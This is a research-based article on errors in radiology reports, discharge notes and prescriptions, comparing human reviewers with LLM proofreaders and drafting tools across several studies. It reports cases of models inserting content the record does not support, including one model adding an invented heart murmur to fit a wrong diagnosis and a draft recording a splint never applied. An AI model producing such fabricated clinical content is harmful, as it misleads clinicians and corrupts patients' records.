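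Even with three passes, five of every six flags were false. Kim and colleagues consider this too many for a busy department and warn of alert fatigue, in which people learn to ignore warnings because most are wrong. Zhou and colleagues raise the same concern, but neither team measured it. The closest evidence from text correction is the experiment by Kuhn and colleagues, in which highlighting doubtful words irritated many users and did not significantly change how many errors they fixed.

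The cost rule shows how fatigue could cancel the benefit of asking. Suppose a flag has a 5 percent chance of being right, L is 1,000 and a is 2. Leaving the text alone costs 50. Asking an attentive reviewer with an r of 0.01 costs 12, so asking is much better, even though 19 out of 20 such flags are wrong. But a reviewer who has got used to dismissing these flags will miss every real error among them, which raises r to 0.05 and the cost of asking to 52, slightly more than leaving the text alone.

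Adding a second tool can reduce the number of errors that people fix. Suppose a tool raises 88 flags, 14 of which are real errors, and a reviewer acts on 95 percent of the real ones, fixing about 13. A second tool adds 100 flags, two of which are real. The reviewer, now less patient, acts on only 75 percent of the 16 real errors, fixing 12. These percentages are invented, but a hospital could measure its own by recording how often reviewers dismiss flags that later prove correct.

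A low positive predictive value can be acceptable when a miss would be very serious. Kim and colleagues point out that hospitals tolerate many false alarms from sepsis and drug-interaction warnings for this reason. A correction tool could likewise flag possible errors at a low threshold for insulin doses and a high one for punctuation.

How disruptive an interruption is also depends on when it comes. Horvitz found that people reading longer emails wanted more time before LookOut offered help, so the program waited longer. Kim and colleagues propose near-immediate alerts for emergency and intensive-care scans, alerts before discharge for routine inpatients, and batched alerts before the next visit for outpatients. Batching interrupts the radiologist less often, but another doctor may act on the report before the batch arrives.

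### The case for silent correction

Correcting simple errors silently saves reviewers a great deal of time. By the higher of the two counts from Tehran, an average report contains about three non-word errors. If reviewers spent five seconds on a question about each one, the 78,643 reports would take roughly 330 hours, or about a tenth of that by the lower count. Those questions would also take attention away from harder ones.

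Software also applies the same rule every time, whereas two typists may resolve the same misspelling differently. If the rule is wrong, someone can correct it once and search for every report it affected. But the software will repeat the mistake in every matching report until someone notices.

The Association for Healthcare Documentation Integrity (AHDI) is an American body for medical typists and scribes. Its *Healthcare Documentation Quality Assessment and Management Best Practices* (2025) states that spellcheck and text expansion can improve both accuracy and productivity, but should not replace proofreading. Under this guidance, a typist who can't verify a word should leave a blank and query the clinician instead of guessing, because "an accurate report is more important than a complete report". Software that silently inserts its best guess for an uncertain word does what the guidance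 forbids typists to do.

Asking can also become a way to avoid work. AHDI warns that typists who leave too many blanks may be skipping research to raise their output. Before leaving a blank, they should replay the audio at different speeds, look elsewhere in the document and check the patient's chart. Software could likewise search the text and the chart before it asks anyone.

The one false alarm that Salam and colleagues found on an error-free report shows the danger of silent correction. The report described a spinal fusion from T7, in the upper back, to S1, at the base of the spine, and Llama 3 proposed changing S1 to L1. A radiologist could reject that at a glance, but a silent change would have shortened the fusion by five vertebrae in the patient's record, and the sentence would still have read normally. Zhou and colleagues disabled automatic correction in their proposed workflow,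 so the radiologist accepts, modifies or rejects each suggestion.

Documented cases of silent substitution come from speech recognition, which also chooses words without asking the clinician. *Can We Ensure Medication Safety with the Use of Speech Recognition Software?*, an article from the American patient-safety organisation ECRI, describes a clinician who dictated an allergy to sulfa drugs, followed by "next". The software recorded an allergy to Xopenex, an asthma drug. ECRI also blames speech recognition for what appears to be the fatal insulin error in the Alabama case, but the Associated Press described a copying error, so the case is weak evidence against speech recognition.

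Some hospitals add a disclaimer to their records warning that speech recognition may have substituted words and asking readers to spot the errors from context. This leaves the checking to people who have neither the dictation nor, in many cases, the image. A better compromise is to make simple corrections automatically, without interrupting the clinician, but mark each one and provide an undo button until the clinician signs.

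### Applying the rule to different kinds of text

A hospital needs a rough value of L for each kind of text. AHDI's *Health Information Management* (2025) offers one starting point: it counts an error as critical if it could harm the patient or alter their treatment. Errors in drug names, doses, side of the body, negations and allergies usually meet that definition, but most misspellings of ordinary words do not.

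| Kind of text | Example | Suggested action |
|---|---|---|
| Unambiguous non-word | "lugns" | Correct silently, with a mark and an undo button |
| Abbreviation that the department uses routinely | "CT" | Say nothing |
| Ambiguous abbreviation | "nitro" | Ask |
| Drug name | "Verapamil" for "Rapamune" | Ask, and show what the drug is for |
| Dose | 80 units for 8 | Ask, and show the prescription |
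| Side | Right in the findings, left in the conclusion | Flag the conflict without choosing a side |
| Negation | A missing "no" | Ask, with a link to the dictation or image |
| Allergy | "Xopenex" for "sulfa" | Ask, and show the earlier allergy record |

A non-word is unambiguous only if just one correction fits. "Enemia" could mean "anemia" or "enema", so it needs a question unless the context shows which was meant. Misspelled drug names belong in the same category as other drug names, even when the misspelling is not a word.

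A dictionary check flags many correct abbreviations, so a department should add its own list to the software. But the software should not expand an abbreviation that has two meanings. The American Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP, 2025) reports that people have read "nitro" as both nitroglycerin and nitroprusside, two different heart and blood-pressure drugs. It also warns against writing "Na bicarbonate" for sodium bicarbonate, because a reader may read it as "no bicarbonate".

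Asking about a drug name is safer than guessing, but choosing from a list can also cause errors. ECRI describes a case in which a prescriber using speech recognition chose procarbazine, a chemotherapy drug, from a list of options instead of prochlorperazine, which treats nausea. A pharmacist noticed that the patient had no history of cancer and called the prescriber. If the list had shown what each drug treats, the prescriber might have caught the error too. ISMP recommends that every prescription include a field for the reason, because it can make such errors easier to notice.

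Spelling gives almost no evidence of whether a dose is wrong, since 8 and 80 are both ordinary numbers. Software can check a dose against the usual range or the prescription, but a value outside the range may be deliberate. Even if the software were right 98 percent of the time, it would still ask under the rule whenever L is high and the reviewer checks the prescription.

Wrong sides are easier to detect, and Wang and colleagues suggest that high-confidence flags on sides and units should trigger an automatic alert. They would treat contradictions and omissions as prompts for the radiologist to review, because the model was less reliable on them, with a precision of 0.75 for contradictions and 0.83 for omissions. An automatic alert still leaves the change to a person, which matters when the text shows that two sides conflict but not which one is right. Similarly, when Horvitz's program couldn't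 work out the time of a meeting, it showed the whole week instead of guessing an hour.

Negations are short, and readers skip over them. ISMP gives the example of a drug label that reads "Not for intrathecal use", meaning nobody should inject the drug into the fluid around the spine. A reader who misses the "Not" gets the opposite instruction. ISMP therefore prefers "IV use only", which is safer if misread. Correction software should not reword a radiologist's negative finding in this way, but it can bold the "no" when it asks about the finding.

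Allergy entries have lasting effects because later prescribers and their ordering software rely on them. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Are electronic prescribing systems increasing the risk of 'look-alike sound-alike' medication errors?* describes a British safety alert about staff recording an allergy to penicillamine, a different drug, when the patient was allergic to penicillin. The patient may then receive a penicillin-based antibiotic and have a fatal reaction. Some systems list penicillamine just above penicillin. In others, the allergy page lists individual drugs but not drug groups, so typing "penicill" brings up only penicillamine. A reviewer shown only that option could not choose the correct entry, so the software should also offer drug groups and let the reviewer type an entry that is not listed.

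## What human reviewers catch, with and without software

### Typists and physicians correcting dictated notes

Medical typists remove most of the errors in dictated notes before a physician reads them. Zhou and colleagues measured this in 217 notes that 144 physicians dictated in 2016. They compared three versions of each note with their own transcript of the recording:

| Version of the note | Errors | Errors per 100 words | Clinically significant errors | Notes with a clinically significant error |
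|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw text from the speech software | 8,161 | 7.4 | 468 | 138 |
| After the typist's edits | 461 | 0.4 | 41 | 32 |
| Signed by the physician | 328 | 0.3 | 21 | 17 |

An error counted as clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone read the note, and so affect the patient's care, the bill or a lawsuit. The typists removed 94 percent of all errors and 91 percent of the clinically significant ones. The physicians then removed 29 percent of the remaining errors, including about half of the clinically significant ones. These figures are net of the errors people added while editing.

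The typists could listen to the recording. Without it, a typist who read "neck veins are evaluated" could not have known that the physician's instruction was to follow up in three to five days. Listening also reveals errors that look fine on the page, such as a dropped word or "Verapamil" in place of "Rapamune".

Everyone in the study edited with the audio, so the figures don't separate its effect from the effects of the typists' skill and time. A breast imaging study that Zhou and colleagues cite has a similar problem. Before adjustment for other differences, 23 percent of reports made with speech recognition had a major error, against 4 percent of reports transcribed by typists, but the typists both listened to the dictation and gave each report a second person's attention. Audio alone is not enough. The volunteers in Kuhn and colleagues' highlighting experiment also listened as they corrected,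 but they weren't professionals and couldn't replay the audio, and they lowered the error rate by less than half.

The physicians in the Zhou study caught some kinds of error more often than others. They removed nine of the 15 drug errors that the typists had left, but none of the 15 errors in physical examination findings. A physician may recognise a wrong drug for a familiar patient more easily than a wrong detail of an examination from the day before, though the numbers are too small to be sure. The physicians also removed 41 percent of the remaining errors that came from unclear speech, but only 24 percent of the omissions, where there is no wrong word on the page to notice.

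Some physicians seem to have signed notes without reading them. Sixteen signed notes still contained the marks that typists use for unintelligible words, and in three of these the missing word was clinically significant. Another signed note listed a "grown mass" instead of a "groin mass". Other physicians clearly read their notes, since they added information to 59 of them and deleted information from 37.

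Even people whose only task is to find errors miss many. Two annotators independently checked 33 of the notes against the transcripts and found 329 errors between them. Both found 171, and only one found the other 158. Most of those 158 were small changes to everyday words, but 32 involved clinical information.

### Three radiologists and Qwen3 in Kunming

An LLM proofreader has no recording to check, so researchers usually compare it with people who see only the text. Wang and colleagues did this in Kunming with errors from routine work, using 95,582 X-ray, CT and MRI reports from March to May 2025. A junior radiologist had drafted each report and a senior radiologist had reviewed it.

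Two radiologists with 18 and 21 years of experience then searched the text of every report. They confirmed 4,716 errors in 4,431 reports, or 4.6 percent. The paper does not specify whether the hospital exported the final versions, but if it did, two people had already missed each of these errors. When one radiologist marked a report as faulty, the other had done the same about 79 percent of the time, and they settled their disagreements by discussion.

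Wang and colleagues first tried five LLMs on 10,000 of the reports. They chose Qwen3, which had the highest accuracy (0.96), over DeepSeek-V3.1, Llama 4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro. Accuracy is a weak basis for the choice, because a program that never flagged anything would have scored about 0.95 if errors were as common in this sample as in the whole collection.

Qwen3's results on the full collection are more informative. Its overall sensitivity was 0.99, and its recall was 0.96 for omissions and 0.93 for contradictions between the findings and the impression. Its error rate was highest in spine reports, where it misclassified 2.2 percent of items, compared with 0.3 percent in head reports. Spine reports contain more description and use many synonyms for the same degenerative changes. Qwen3's balanced accuracy was 0.98 at the first hospital and 0.94 on 44,839 reports from a second.

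Wang and colleagues compared Qwen3 with three radiologists on 300 reports drawn at random from those known to contain errors. The model and the radiologists had to find each error and assign it to one of five categories. The table below groups omissions and contradictions as interpretive errors, and wrong sides, wrong words and slips such as wrong units as factual errors.

| Reader | Correctly classified, of 335 errors | Interpretive errors | Factual errors | Seconds per report |
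|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 320 (96%) | 94% | 97% | 6 |
| Radiologist with 10 years' experience | 223 (67%) | 62% | 70% | 56 |
| Radiologist with 6 years' experience | 178 (53%) | 58% | 49% | 61 |
| Radiologist with 3 years' experience | 152 (45%) | 51% | 41% | 68 |

The radiologists got no credit for a third to a half of the errors, but they may have noticed some of them, because credit depended on choosing the right category. For example, a radiologist who noticed "right" in the findings and "left" in the impression, but classified it as a contradiction, got no credit if the reference answer was a wrong-side error. The radiologists had practised the categories on only five reports. Wang and colleagues report the simpler measure, whether a reader found any error in a faulty report, in a supplement.

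The radiologists also had no images or clinical history. At work, a radiologist who doubts which knee is injured can open the scan, but in this test they could only compare one sentence with another. Because every report contained an error, the test could not measure false alarms. Listing too many errors did not lower a reader's score, so the scoring favoured readers who flagged most freely.

Some of the gap is probably real. Qwen3 led each radiologist by at least 27 percentage points in both groups of errors, and confusion over categories would have to be very common to explain the whole gap. The same three radiologists later rated Qwen3's explanations of the errors 4.57 out of 5 on average, so they mostly agreed with its reasons once they saw them.

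### Why the human scores vary so much

In other comparisons, radiologists ranged from far behind an LLM to slightly ahead of it. According to *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, Gertz and colleagues planted common errors in 200 reports, and senior radiologists found more of them than GPT-4 did. In their head CT study, Kim and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 400 reports, half of them with planted errors. Human readers did much worse than the model on factual errors. In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) planted 64 errors in 50 emergency reports and mixed those reports with 50 correct ones.

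| Reports | Errors | Found by the LLM | Found by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| General radiology (Gertz) | Planted | GPT-4: 83% | Senior radiologists 89%, attendings and residents 80% |
| Head CT | Planted, factual only | GPT-4: 89% | 33–69% |
| Emergency radiology | Planted | DeepSeek-R1: 84% | Residents 52–53%, more experienced radiologists 69–94% |
| Wenzhou | Real | DeepSeek-R1: 83% | Radiologists 76–82% |
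| Kunming | Real, right category required | Qwen3: 96% | 45–67% |

Experience explains part of the variation between reviewers. In the emergency study, the best of the experienced radiologists outperformed DeepSeek-R1, while the residents found barely half of the errors. One resident found only a quarter of the critical omissions and the other found half, while DeepSeek-R1 found all of them.

The LLM's score, and therefore how it compares with the residents, also depends partly on the prompt. DeepSeek-R1 found 61 percent of the errors in the emergency reports with a plain prompt and 84 percent after the researchers added six example reports. With the plain prompt, it would have ranked below all the experienced radiologists.

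All the readers in these studies knew they were looking for errors, and in most of the studies at least half of the reports had some. A radiologist who signs a hundred reports a day, nearly all of them correct, may well catch a smaller share of the errors. Because fatigue doesn't affect the LLM, these tests could make people look better against it than they would in daily work, although the lack of images makes them look worse.

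In the Wenzhou study, Zhou and colleagues found that radiologists raised fewer false alarms than DeepSeek-R1. The false-positive rate was 3 percent for DeepSeek-R1, 1 percent for junior radiologists, zero for senior radiologists, 13 percent for doctors from other specialties and 17 percent for people without medical training. On 800 real emergency reports, DeepSeek-R1 found 117 errors with a positive predictive value of 56.5 percent, so it also raised about 90 false alarms.

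### Doctors and LLMs looking for medical mistakes

The errors in radiology reports are mostly slips of wording. *MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024) tested whether doctors and LLMs could find mistakes of medical judgement, such as a wrong diagnosis or drug. It used 3,848 clinical texts, each either correct or containing one planted error. Most come from medical exam questions, and the faulty ones have a wrong answer written into the patient's story. The other 488 are hospital notes from three health systems in Seattle. In the faulty notes, the planted error had to contradict at least two other parts of the note, so that a reader could find it from the text.

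Two doctors judged 569 of the 925 texts in the test set. The first was right about whether a text contained an error 79.6 percent of the time and the second 71.6 percent. Of the LLMs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet came closest to the doctors, at 70.2 percent, and OpenAI's o1-preview scored 67.5 percent.

These totals hide very different ways of reading. Combining the published recall for each type of error with the overall accuracy gives these approximate rates for the two models:

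| Model | Share of errors found | Share of correct texts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 95% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63% | 22% |

The first doctor found 72 to 83 percent of the errors, depending on the type, and the second found 43 to 82 percent. o1-preview found more errors than either doctor but scored lower because it flagged well over half of the correct texts.

The model's accuracy also fell from 73 percent on the exam-based texts to 58 percent on the hospital notes, where the doctors scored 76 and 77 percent. Ben Abacha and colleagues suggest that the exam questions, which are public, may have been in its training data. Locating an error was harder than judging whether there was one, even for a doctor. The first doctor made that judgment correctly for 76 percent of the hospital notes but identified the right sentence in only 42 percent.

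A suggested correction can make a note worse. In one example, a young man collapses while pitching in a baseball game and is diagnosed with aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, although the note also records "no audible murmurs". The right diagnosis was hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle. Both doctors and four OpenAI models corrected the error. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept the wrong diagnosis and changed the examination instead, adding a murmur to match. A reviewer who accepted this suggestion would have put an invented finding into the record and removed the clue that the diagnosis was wrong.

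In another text, a woman with anaemia and heartburn has a test for blood in her stool when she should have been referred for an endoscopy. Neither doctor found the error, nor did any of the models in the paper's example. The first doctor proposed a test for a different problem, the second found nothing wrong, and the OpenAI models changed the text's details about her pulse or vitamin supplements.

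Ben Abacha and colleagues scored the corrections by comparing their wording with a reference answer, which is a poor way to judge them. The correction "X-linked agammaglobulinemia" loses points if the reference answer is "Bruton agammaglobulinemia", although both name the same immune disease. The evaluation of *MedGuards* (2026), a newer system in which several LLM agents work together, therefore also included human ratings, from 0 to 3, of its corrections on MEDEC.

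*A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025) gives two other scores on the benchmark, both from a 2024 competition. PromptMind, a combination of several LLMs, detected errors with 62 percent accuracy, and a system called HSE NLP with 52 percent. Both scored below the two doctors. MEDEC is still used, for instance in the test suite *Medmarks* (2026), but the doctors' lead was measured against 2024 models and is weak evidence of how doctors would compare with current ones.

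### Radiologists with an automatic alert

In all these comparisons, people and software worked separately. A hospital needs to know what happens when a reviewer sees the software's flags, and two groups have measured this in routine work.

*RadCLARE* runs at Union Hospital in Wuhan. It combines a 110-million-parameter language model, trained on 1.4 million reports, with fixed rules about, for example, which organs belong to which sex. Alerts appear within seconds after a report is submitted, and the radiologist decides whether to change the text.

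In a test on 1,000 reports from before its introduction, RadCLARE found 437 of 506 errors (86 percent) and raised 58 false alarms. It found 88 percent of the spelling mistakes but only 27 of 35 wrong sides (77 percent). The hospital then compared the error rate in finished reports for the year before the launch and the 16 months after it:

| Type of error | Before (571,264 reports) | After (873,030 reports) | Fall |
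|---|---|---|---|
| Any error | 4.19% | 0.85% | 80% |
| Spelling | 4.13% | 0.87% | 79% |
| Wrong side | 0.06% | 0.02% | 62% |
| Wrong type of scan | 0.18% | 0.09% | 50% |
| Wrong age | 0.04% | 0.02% | 38% |

(The "any error" row apparently counts faulty reports and the others count errors, which would explain why spelling errors exceed the total after the launch.)

A before-and-after comparison can show that errors became rarer around the time the software arrived, but not that the software was the cause, because anything else that changed in those months, such as new staff, new report templates or a campaign against typing errors, would also affect the result. In Wuhan, the size and timing of the fall make some effect from the software likely. The error rate dropped for X-ray, CT and MRI reports, by day and night, and among senior and less senior radiologists.

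The comparison also can't show how the software helped. Radiologists may have corrected what it flagged, or they may have typed more carefully because they knew it was checking their text. Several told the researchers that they had become more careful. Greater care is a benefit, but it could fade, and it doesn't show how well they judged the alerts.

The error counts are a bigger problem. The team did not have the staff to read all 1.4 million reports, and the paper does not explain how they counted errors in the reports they didn't read. If they used RadCLARE, both counts omit the errors it cannot detect, and the 0.85 percent includes flags that radiologists saw and left alone.

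Even then, the figures are inconsistent. The paper describes the 1,000 test reports as randomly selected, but the 87.3 percent accuracy it gives is possible only if about half of them had an error. At a rate of 4.19 percent, about 42 would have had one. RadCLARE also wrongly flagged about 12 percent of the correct reports in the test, so if it had counted the errors in the whole collection, its false alarms alone would have exceeded 4.19 percent. The test sample was probably not typical of the hospital's reports, and the fall from 4.19 to 0.85 percent suggests an improvement but does not reliably measure its size.

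A hospital could get a firmer answer by giving the tool to a randomly chosen group of radiologists first, and having reviewers who don't know which reports had alerts count the errors in a sample of reports from each group. RadCLARE's developers plan randomised trials.

### Suggestions and checks at an online pharmacy

The other group, Pais, Liu and colleagues (2024), studied prescriptions. *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* describes MEDIC, a system at Amazon Pharmacy. Doctors send directions for taking a drug, often in shorthand. A technician rewrites them in standard wording that the patient can follow, and a pharmacist checks the result against the prescription. Methotrexate is often taken weekly, and a technician who types "once daily" instead of "once weekly" could cause a lethal overdose.

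MEDIC proposes complete directions, which the technician can use, edit or ignore. As the technician types, it also compares the new text with the doctor's and flags any difference in meaning. It therefore has the source to check against, which most proofreaders of radiology reports lack. To write a suggestion, a small language model picks out details such as the dose, route and frequency, and fixed rules assemble them into a sentence. The rules also block suggestions that look wrong, such as those that have no frequency or conflict with a drug database. They blocked about one suggestion in five.

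Pais and colleagues had people review the output of several systems on 1,200 prescriptions. A rival model, trained on 1.5 million past directions, made 1.51 times as many serious mistakes as MEDIC overall, but only 0.58 times as many on the prescriptions where MEDIC made a suggestion. MEDIC did better overall because it left the difficult prescriptions to the technician, while the rival produced directions for all of them.

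The pharmacy then used MEDIC in its daily work and counted near-misses, meaning errors that the pharmacist catches and sends back before the drug reaches the patient. Near-misses involving directions fell by 33 percent. Technicians also used the suggestions 28.5 percent more often than before and made 44.3 percent fewer edits to the ones they used.

MEDIC replaced an older suggestion system, so the 33 percent is the gain from better software. The study doesn't show how technicians would have done without software. It was also a before-and-after comparison. The suggestions and flags ran together, so it is unclear how much each contributed. In an offline test on 795 past near-misses, the flags caught 95.1 percent. Pais and colleagues report that performance differed in live use because of unpredictable staff behaviour and data problems, but they give no figure.

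Near-misses are also an awkward measure, because they depend on the pharmacist:

near-misses = errors by technicians × share that the pharmacist catches

Near-misses, the errors a pharmacist catches, can fall because technicians make fewer errors or because the pharmacist catches fewer of them. Suppose technicians make 100 errors and the pharmacist catches 90. If better suggestions cut the errors to 67 and the pharmacist still catches 90 percent, near-misses fall to about 60 and about seven errors reach patients. If technicians still make 100 errors but the pharmacist, reassured by tidy wording, catches only 60 percent, near-misses also fall to 60, but 40 errors reach patients. These numbers are invented, and nothing in the study suggests that the pharmacists became less careful. To rule out that possibility, the pharmacy would have to recheck a sample of the directions that pharmacists had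 approved.

### Which errors people and software miss

The Wenzhou study gives the clearest picture by type of error, because four radiologists and DeepSeek-R1 read the same 120 real errors:

| Type of error | Number | DeepSeek-R1 | Radiologists, average | Radiologists, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 19 | 53% | 78% | 53–89% |
| Omission | 32 | 78% | 73% | 56–88% |
| Semantic error | 27 | 93% | 79% | 70–89% |
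| Wrong location | 29 | 97% | 91% | 79–97% |
| Other | 13 | 92% | 69% | 62–77% |

Compared with the model, the radiologists did best at catching text that should not be there, such as a leftover template sentence. The model did better on wrong words and on the mixed group of other errors. There were so few errors of each type that one or two more catches would change a percentage noticeably. The radiologists also differed from each other as much as they did from the model. One found 18 of the 32 omissions and another found 28.

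Other studies also suggest that the software is good at catching small, checkable errors. The four LLMs that Salam and colleagues tested found 88 percent of planted errors in numbers and units, but only 70 percent of errors in interpretation. Qwen3 was also slightly better on factual errors than on interpretive ones. But GPT-4.1 missed most of the impossible findings that Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues planted. People show no such consistent pattern. In Kunming, the most experienced radiologist did better on factual errors, and the other two did better on interpretive ones.

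These comparisons leave out the errors on which people have the greatest advantage, namely those that only the recording or the image can reveal.

If people and software miss different errors, they should find more together than either does alone. The share that at least one of them finds is

1 − share that both miss

If a radiologist finds 80 percent of the errors and a model finds 83 percent, their combined total depends on how much their misses overlap. If the radiologist misses everything the model misses, the pair finds 83 percent. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.20 × 0.17, or about 3 percent, of the errors, and together they find about 97 percent. Overall detection rates can't show which case is closer to the truth.

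The Wenzhou figures by type narrow the range. One of the junior radiologists missed only two of the 19 additions, while DeepSeek-R1 missed nine, so the radiologist must have found at least seven that the model missed. The model missed only two of the 27 semantic errors and the radiologist missed six, so the model must have found at least four of those six. Repeating this for every type gives the following limits:

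| Type of error | Missed by the junior radiologist | Missed by DeepSeek-R1 | Most that both can have missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 2 | 9 | 2 |
| Omission | 14 | 7 | 7 |
| Semantic error | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong location | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Other | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| All | 27 | 20 | 13 |

Together, the radiologist and the model found somewhere between 107 (89 percent) and all of the 120 errors. The radiologist alone found 78 percent, and the model alone found 83 percent. A radiologist working with the model would match the combined figure only by reading each report in full, as carefully as they would without it, and accepting every correct flag.

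## How reviewers let wrong text through

Reviewers who work with an LLM also have to catch its own mistakes. Once a clinician approves a faulty draft or a wrong suggestion, the error enters the record under their name.

### AI drafts in a children's emergency department

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a randomised trial from October 2026 that compared an LLM's drafts with the text doctors finally approved. The researchers assigned 153 children leaving a paediatric emergency department to two groups. For one group, staff assembled the discharge documents from standard templates. For the other, an LLM running on the hospital's own computers wrote a draft, which a doctor reviewed. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of whom had AI drafts.

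The doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts (83 percent). They removed most of the claims that the patient's record did not support, but missed most of the abbreviations that the LLM had expanded wrongly:

| Error in the AI draft | Number | Corrected | Share corrected | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | 22 | 18 | 82% | 61–93% |
| Wrong expansion of an abbreviation | 22 | 6 | 27% | 13–48% |

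The intervals, calculated from the counts by Wilson's method, are wide because 22 is a small number. They don't overlap, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. But the method assumes the errors are independent. If the LLM expanded one abbreviation the same wrong way in eight drafts, or one hurried doctor signed many of them, the true uncertainty is larger. The trial also covered only one hospital, and another department's abbreviations might be easier or harder to check.

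Doctors changed 83 percent of the drafts but left 20 of the 44 errors in place. A hospital that counted only edits would miss those errors and might conclude that the review was working. To find them, someone has to compare each draft with the final version and with the patient's record. According to *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, a qualitative analysis of such edits, little research has compared real drafts from AI scribes with the notes that clinicians finalised.

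The counts do not show how many of the 20 errors were in the ten drafts that doctors left unchanged. A doctor who missed an error in one of those may have barely read the draft, whereas a doctor who missed one in an edited draft had worked on the text and still overlooked it.

None of the errors seems to have been dangerous. The researchers found no seriously consequential discrepancies in the final records meant for physicians, with or without AI, but with only 58 AI-assisted records, the true rate of such discrepancies with AI could be as high as about 5 percent. The trial's main question was how well families understood the documents, and both groups understood them about equally well. The researchers did not follow the children's long-term health.

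### Why a wrong expansion is hard to notice

Suppose a doctor's note reads "D/C meds: amoxicillin", meaning that a child should take the antibiotic at home after discharge. "D/C" can also mean "discontinue", and if the LLM writes "Discontinued medications: amoxicillin", the document implies that the child has stopped taking it. A reviewer may miss the error because the line is grammatical, the drug is right and discharge documents often have such a heading. The doctor who typed "D/C" also knows what it meant, and may recognise the line without reading the new word closely.

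An unsupported addition is more likely than a wrongly expanded abbreviation to conflict with what the doctor remembers. If the draft mentions a normal chest X-ray and nobody took one, the doctor can notice the mistake without opening the original note. The addition is also simpler to correct, because the doctor only has to delete the sentence rather than work out what an abbreviation stood for.

A wrong expansion also hides the original ambiguity. A reader who sees "D/C meds" may stop to ask what it means, but one who sees "Discontinued medications" has no reason to ask. Silently correcting "hom" to "home" causes the same problem.

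The trial did not test this explanation. Some doctors may have noticed a wrong expansion and left it because it seemed harmless, which would fit the lack of serious discrepancies. Researchers could find out by asking doctors to mark every error they noticed, including those they left uncorrected.

### Faulty replies to patients' messages

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested doctors on a different kind of draft, replies to messages that patients send through a hospital's website. As Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes, 20 practising primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area each reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies in a simulation. Four of the drafts contained a serious error:

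- One misspelled the name of a drug.
- One gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination.
- One failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- One treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

In the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. On average, the doctors missed about two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one doctor corrected all four. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and seven to nine sent each faulty reply unchanged.

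Some doctors edited a faulty reply without correcting its error. At least 13 missed each error and no more than nine sent the draft unchanged, so at least four must have done this with each faulty reply. Only five doctors caught the ketoacidosis error, so at least six must have edited that reply without fixing it. These doctors may have improved the tone or shortened a sentence while leaving the dangerous advice in place.

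In a survey after the task, 90 percent of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance and 75 percent considered the drafts safe to use. Their opinions were therefore a poor guide to how many errors they had missed.

The study was small, and every doctor worked with AI drafts, so it cannot show how many would have recognised the ketoacidosis without them. Two of the four errors were failures of medical judgement, which are harder to catch than a wrong word.

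Doctors may also treat such drafts differently at work than in the simulation. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in real-world pilots made little use of the drafts and nearly always had to edit them before sending. A doctor at work can ignore a poor draft and write a reply from scratch, whereas doctors in the simulation were asked to review all 18. But frequent editing is weak evidence that doctors catch errors, because many doctors in the simulation edited a reply and left the error in.

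### When editing lowers the score

Doctors can also remove useful text from a good draft. Song, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, had six emergency physicians at a South Korean hospital write discharge notes for 50 past cases. After an hour's break, the physicians edited an LLM's drafts for the same cases. Three other physicians then scored the notes written without AI, the unedited drafts and the edited notes from 1 to 5, without knowing which was which:

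| Average score | Written without AI | Unedited AI draft | Edited AI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.03 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
| Correctness | 4.20 | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Conciseness | 4.11 | 3.98 | 4.23 |
| Clinical utility | 3.85 | 4.16 | 4.17 |

The edited notes scored lower than the unedited drafts on completeness and correctness, but higher on conciseness. The physicians probably cut material they thought the next reader did not need, and the scorers counted some of it as missing. This may be a reasonable trade-off, since the edited notes and the drafts were about equally useful overall. But in cases that needed a specialist's opinion, the scorers found the unedited drafts more useful.

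The drop in completeness and correctness may not be real. The scorers saw each draft six times, once with each physician's notes, and could have started to recognise it. When Song and colleagues counted only the first time each scorer saw a case, the edited notes were still more concise, but the other differences from the drafts were no longer significant. That analysis used a sixth of the ratings, so it could easily have missed a small difference. The scorers also agreed only weakly about correctness.

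A separate check of the 50 drafts found one invented statement, that staff had applied a splint and a dressing. Five of the six physicians removed it. The least experienced physician left it in, and the resulting note recorded treatment the patient never received.

### Wrong suggestions and unflagged errors

A reviewer using software that marks possible errors may accept a bad suggestion and make correct text wrong, or overlook a real error because the software did not flag it. Software that raises fewer false alarms gives reviewers fewer chances to make the first mistake, but may make the second more likely if they come to trust it to find every error.

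In 2005, *The New York Times* printed "trustiness" in a review of a comedy show whose host had popularised the word "truthiness". Someone at the paper had probably accepted a spellchecker's suggestion. "Truthiness" was not in Microsoft Word's dictionary, and "trustiness" was the first replacement Word suggested (Oxford University Press, 2007).

Dennis Galletta, a professor of information systems, and colleagues tested both kinds of mistake in an experiment published in 2005. They asked 65 students to correct a business letter in Word 2003, with the spelling and grammar checker on for 37 of them and off for 28. The letter contained five errors that the checker flagged, five correct passages that it also flagged, and five errors that it missed, such as "role-out" for "roll-out".

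The researchers divided the students into two groups by their verbal scores on university entrance tests:

| Passage in the letter | Result with the checker on |
|---|---|
| Real error, flagged | Both groups corrected more, and the lower scorers caught up with the higher scorers |
| Correct text, flagged | Both groups made more wrong changes |
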